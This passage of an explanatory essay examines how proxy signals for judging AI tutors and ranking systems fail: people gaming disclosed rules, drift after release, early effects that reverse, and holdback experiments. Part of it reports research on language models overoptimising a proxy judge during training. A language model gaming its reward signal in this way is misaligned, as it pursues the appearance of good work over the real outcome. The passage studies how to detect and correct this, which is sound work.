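| Reward, rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
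| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

The robust rule was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one when nobody had a reason to game it, but more accurate when people did. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the paper, estimates that disclosure reduced accuracy by 23% for ordinary rules and 9.3% for robust ones (standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points).

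Phone use predicted some characteristics poorly to begin with, explaining about 2% of the variation in income. Part of the robust rule's advantage may therefore come simply from its smaller weights. Björkegren and colleagues suggest this may be why it also did better when the rule was secret.

If a school gave prizes for next-problem success, for example, students could game the tutor company's signal by copying answers or asking for easier problems. To measure this risk, the company could offer a random group of students a small bonus for raising each signal.

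The company couldn't apply the Kenyan formula directly, because the formula assumes that changing the behaviour leaves the true characteristic unchanged. Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, but a student who tries to solve more problems may well learn some mathematics. The company should therefore give the later test to the students with bonuses as well. If a bonus raises both next-problem success and test scores, the company has no reason to reduce the signal's weight. If only next-problem success rises, the company should reduce the weight or block the trick, for example by no longer letting students control the difficulty.

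Paying people to try every possible trick would be expensive, so the tutor company could first ask people to predict which are easiest. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers, field staff and online workers, how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.75 with the experimental estimates, although the respondents generally expected gaming to be easier than it was. Teachers and students could probably make similarly useful predictions, and the company could run paid tests only on the tricks they consider easiest.

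## Checking for drift after release

A signal can pass every trial before release and still stop tracking the outcome afterwards. This drift can happen because the system changes, because users adapt to it, or because different people start using it for different tasks. Each cause needs a different remedy, so the company has to tell them apart.

### Signs of each kind of drift

The tutor company will keep updating its tutor, and the supplier of the judge model may update the judge too. Sigerson and colleagues point out that some algorithms change without anyone working on them, because they learn from the data they collect. If a tutor update causes the drift, the relation between signal and test scores changes from the date of the update, but only among students who received it. The judge is easier to check. The company can store a few hundred sessions from its first trial and rescore them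 with the judge every month. If their average score shifts by more than the judge's usual random variation, the judge has changed.

Users adapt when the novelty wears off or when they learn how to get what they want. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, the appeal of warm chatbots wore off. When users have adapted, long-standing users respond differently from newcomers using the same version in the same week. But students who stay for months aren't a random sample, so the company should randomise the starting date. It can give half of an arm the new tutor in September and the other half in November, then compare the halves in December.

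A change in the mix of users can change the relation between next-problem success and test scores, even if no individual student changes. Suppose a rise of one percentage point in next-problem success is worth 0.5 test points among older students and 0.1 among younger ones. In the first trial, 80% of the students were older, so an equal rise of one percentage point in both groups was worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 test points on average. A year later, several primary schools have joined, only 40% of the students are older, and the same rise is worth 0.26 points. The old figure now overstates gains by about 60%. Because the relation within each group hasn't changed, the company can correct the figure by averaging the groups in their new proportions.

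Short experiments have a similar problem from the start. Sigerson and colleagues note that these experiments include too many very active users and miss anyone who doesn't open the app during the test.

### Early effects that later reversed

Users may take longer to adapt to a change than a typical experiment lasts, in which case the early effect can have the wrong sign. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases. In one, Facebook switched off some of the quality terms in its ranking formula for a randomly chosen group of users. These terms lower the rank of content such as clickbait and links to pages crowded with advertisements. In the other, YouTube lowered the rank of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Sigerson and colleagues describe a further experiment, in which Facebook sent people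 only the notifications it considered relevant.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, fewer quality terms | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube, tabloid-style videos ranked lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Facebook, only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent higher after a year |

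Some of this evidence is second-hand. The one-month Facebook figure comes from a leaked internal document, the two-year result from a journalist's book, and the YouTube figures from an employee quoted in another book. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the size of the later effects. Facebook presumably kept changing its ranking during those two years, so users' growing disappointment may not fully explain the two-year result.

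According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), low-quality posts attract clicks because a click measures immediate appeal, and the most appealing posts are often the most disappointing. Dishonest publishers can exploit this by choosing the most clickable headline whether or not it is true, while honest publishers are limited to true ones. The most-clicked headlines are therefore disproportionately false, and readers never learn to spot the false ones perfectly.

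Retention often falls when platforms show less nudity, abuse or extreme partisanship. A company that cares about these harms for their own sake therefore has to measure them directly, because even a very long experiment on retention may not reveal them.

### Bing's degraded search results

At Microsoft's search engine, Bing, the choice of signal mattered as much as the length of the experiment. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Bing used both measures to judge its progress. Kohavi and colleagues argue that users would eventually have switched to another search engine, but they did not measure this.

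To find a better signal, they divided the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

A session ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. Poor search results increase the number of queries per session, since people need more attempts to finish the same task. Kohavi and colleagues recommend trying to increase sessions per user instead, because satisfied people come back more often.

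In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) deliberately gave about half of 2.2 million users an older and worse ranking algorithm for 47 days in early 2011. On the first day, these users made 3.66 queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group. Their sessions per user rose for three days before starting to fall, and the fall became statistically significant only after almost two weeks, so a one-week experiment would have missed it.

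Another signal, the query success rate, fell almost as soon as the search results got worse. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. The tutor company could look for a similar signal, such as whether a student who has asked for help then finishes the problem without asking again.

The early rise in sessions was not statistically significant, so the experiment supports the claim that queries are a misleading signal more strongly than the claim that loyalty first improves and then declines. The effect on loyalty was also small. Over the whole period, users with the worse algorithm were active on about 0.3% fewer days, and they were no more likely to abandon the search engine.

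### Why reversals can be rare and still matter

Most of the experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop did not think reversals were common, and much of the published evidence supports their view. Kohavi and colleagues, for instance, could not find an experiment at Microsoft in which a significant effect in one direction became significant in the other. At Pinterest, a change to badges raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, so the effect shrank considerably but did not reverse.

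Even the short-run version of the outcome, which the experts considered hard to beat as a signal, can have the right direction and still be far off in size. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half of its final value, according to the workshop's participants. If it approaches that value exponentially, as Google found for the number of advertisements shown, then

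effect after t days = final effect × (1 − 2^(−t/30)).

A one-week experiment would show about 15% of the final effect, a two-week experiment 28%, and a three-month experiment 88%. A company that treated the one-week figure as the final effect would underestimate the benefit or harm almost sevenfold.

Reversals can be rare overall because they are concentrated in particular kinds of change. The experts named changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. As an invented example, suppose a platform tests 1,000 changes. 950 are ordinary and reverse 1% of the time, while 50 trade quality for immediate appeal and reverse 40% of the time, so about 3% reverse overall. But an optimiser that rewards quick reactions will favour changes with immediate appeal. If they make up half of the changes it finds, about 20% of its changes will reverse. A developer therefore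 can't assume that a low reversal rate among past experiments will apply to a trained system.

The length of the comparison matters too. Netflix's early decisions matched the 63-day result about 95% of the time. But Facebook's reversal appeared at some point between one month and two years, so a two-month comparison might have missed it.

Nobody knows how common reversals are, and Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is still scarce. The experts think that published cases exaggerate the rate, because a reversal makes a more interesting story than an effect that stays the same. Experiments inside companies are also a selected sample. Teams usually end an ordinary experiment early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad, and reserve long-term holdbacks for their most important changes. Early stopping could hide reversals. If YouTube had stopped its experiment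 after three weeks because watch time was down, nobody would have learned that it later recovered.

### Notifications on day 7

A company's own staff can cause drift once they know which signal counts. One workshop participant gave a hypothetical example. A team analyses past experiments and finds that changes which raised activity on day 7 also tended to raise it on day 60. The team then starts sending users a notification every seven days, which could raise activity on day 7 without raising it on day 60.

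In the past experiments, people were probably more active on day 7 because the product had become more useful to them, and it was still useful on day 60. A notification brings people back on day 7 without making the product better. Suppose each extra percentage point of activity on day 7 used to go with an extra half point on day 60. If the notification raises day-7 activity by 6 points, the old relation predicts a gain of 3 points on day 60, but the actual gain could be zero. Day-60 activity could even fall if people find the notifications annoying.

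The company can easily spot this kind of gaming by looking at the neighbouring days, because activity jumps on day 7 but not on day 6 or 8. It could also measure each user on a randomly chosen day of the second week, so that a single well-timed notification has little effect on the result. A team could still send notifications every day, so the company would also need to check activity on day 60.

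### The cumulative holdback

Many small launches can have a combined effect that no single experiment would detect. A *cumulative holdback* measures this effect by keeping a random group of users on the old version while everyone else receives each new change. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically decide on a launch after one or two weeks, but judge a team's work by comparison with a holdback over 6 to 12 months. Some holdbacks last much longer. In 2016 Twitter began keeping about 1% of its users on a chronological feed, and a 2022 paper reported that this group saw about 38% fewer posts per day.

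To detect a combined effect of 0.03 standard deviations with 80% power, the tutor company needs to hold back

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / 0.03² = 7.85 / 0.0009 ≈ 8,700 students.

This is half the earlier formula's number per arm, because the other group is so large that its average has almost no sampling error. If the comparison group has only 100,000 students, the company needs to hold back about 9,550. These figures assume that everyone takes the later test. If the company has to pay for each test, it would do better to test about 17,400 students from each group.

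An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is 0.6 points on the test. If ten changes contribute equally to that effect, each adds only 0.06 points, and detecting one of them in a separate trial would take about 1.7 million students per arm.

The company can also use the holdback to check its signal. Suppose it launched those ten changes because they raised the judge score, and its forecasts of their effects on the test add up to 1.5 points. The holdback shows a gain of 0.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.0. The forecasts were clearly too high, but drift is only one possible reason. The company launched the versions with the best estimates, so luck probably inflated the forecasts from the beginning. Some of the changes may also have overlapping effects, which would make their combined gain smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

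The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations or show which of the ten changes helped. One change might have lowered test scores while the other nine raised them. The comparison also measures the effect of everything students experienced during the year, which may differ from the effect of using the latest tutor for a year. To get evidence about one signal, the company should hold back only the changes it chose using that signal and give the group all its other improvements. That may be impossible if a single training run produced several changes. To compare kinds of change, the company could hold back new explanations from one group and new problems from another, but each group would need about 8,700 students.

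A holdback also requires engineers to keep the old version working, and its students miss out on whatever the new one does better. If the changes do add 0.6 points, the 8,700 students would lose an average of 0.6 points each. The company should therefore set an end date and replace the group regularly. It should also assign a fixed share of new students to the holdback as they join. Otherwise, the group would gradually become one of long-standing students, and the comparison would mix the effect of the changes with differences between the students in each group.

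### Re-estimating the signal on recent experiments

If the relation between signal and outcome has changed, the company can re-estimate it from recent experiments. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a relation learned from old notification experiments can become outdated as companies test new kinds of notification. But dropping the old experiments leaves fewer to work with, so the new estimate is less certain. Suppose the trial-level correlation was 0.7 in the company's first 60 experiments and 0.4 in its latest 20. The difference is only about 1.6 standard errors by Fisher's method, so it could easily be due to chance.

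Each year, the company could repeat an old trial by giving new students the same three tutors: the original, the one with clearer explanations and the one that praises every attempt. If the tutors' effects on ratings and test scores differ from those in the first trial by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the students or their circumstances, because the tutors have not changed.

### Refreshing expert feedback during training

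A system changes fastest while it is being trained, so a signal may need renewing even before release. The formula by Gao and colleagues predicted that fresh preference data would reduce overoptimisation, but they did not test this. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried a version of the idea:

1. Train a language model against a proxy, which is another language model that scores its work.
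2. Stop when an expert's scores start to fall.
3. Collect the expert's written comments on the model's latest work.
4. Use the comments to update the proxy, then continue training.

They trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger language model played the expert in both cases. To find out how much improvement was possible, they also trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 of them. The table shows how much of that improvement each cheaper method achieved:

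| Method | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy given new rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times less expert feedback | about 35%, with 30 times less |
| Proxy retrained on the expert's feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times less, or 100% with 3 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |

Retraining the proxy worked much better than rewriting its rubric. For research plans, rewriting the rubric was no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Ye and Benton retrained the proxy at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall. The expert's written comments were important. In the story task, a proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores led to overoptimisation within 200 training steps of every update.

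Agreement between the proxy and the expert declined during training, so a correlation measured at the start soon went out of date. Ye and Benton also found overoptimisation hard to reverse. In the runs with rubrics, they therefore had the expert check about 100 pieces of work every 50 training steps, and used most of their expert feedback for these checks and for choosing between proxies.

The results come from two tasks, with only one or two runs of each method, and human experts may be less consistent than a language model. An expert's opinion is also only a proxy. The tutor company could ask teachers to comment on new sessions every few days and use the comments to update its judge, but it would still need the later test to find out whether students learn more from the tutor that teachers prefer.

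### Provisional use and accelerated drug approval

Sometimes a company will want to use a promising signal before it has enough evidence. Drug regulators face the same choice. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began granting accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions that lacked good treatments. A drug's maker can win this approval by showing an improvement in a signal, such as a smaller tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. It must then run a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit to patients, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails.

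The scheme seems to work better when the confirmatory trial is under way before the accelerated approval, as the drug then tends to reach full approval or withdrawal sooner. The most notorious case is Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in June 2021 although none of the 11 members of its advisory committee had recommended approval. A congressional investigation found that the FDA had collaborated inappropriately with the manufacturer, Biogen. The FDA also approved the drug for all Alzheimer's patients, although Biogen had tested it only on people with early disease and mild symptoms.

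The tutor company could adopt a similar rule with stricter conditions. It could use a new signal for six months, only for the age group and kinds of change in its first trial, and automatically return to the old tutor if a confirmatory trial has not shown a benefit by then. It must choose the holdback for that trial before the release, because once every student has the new tutor, no randomised control group is left. Moving some students back to the old tutor would test the effect of losing the new one, which may differ from the effect of never having had it.
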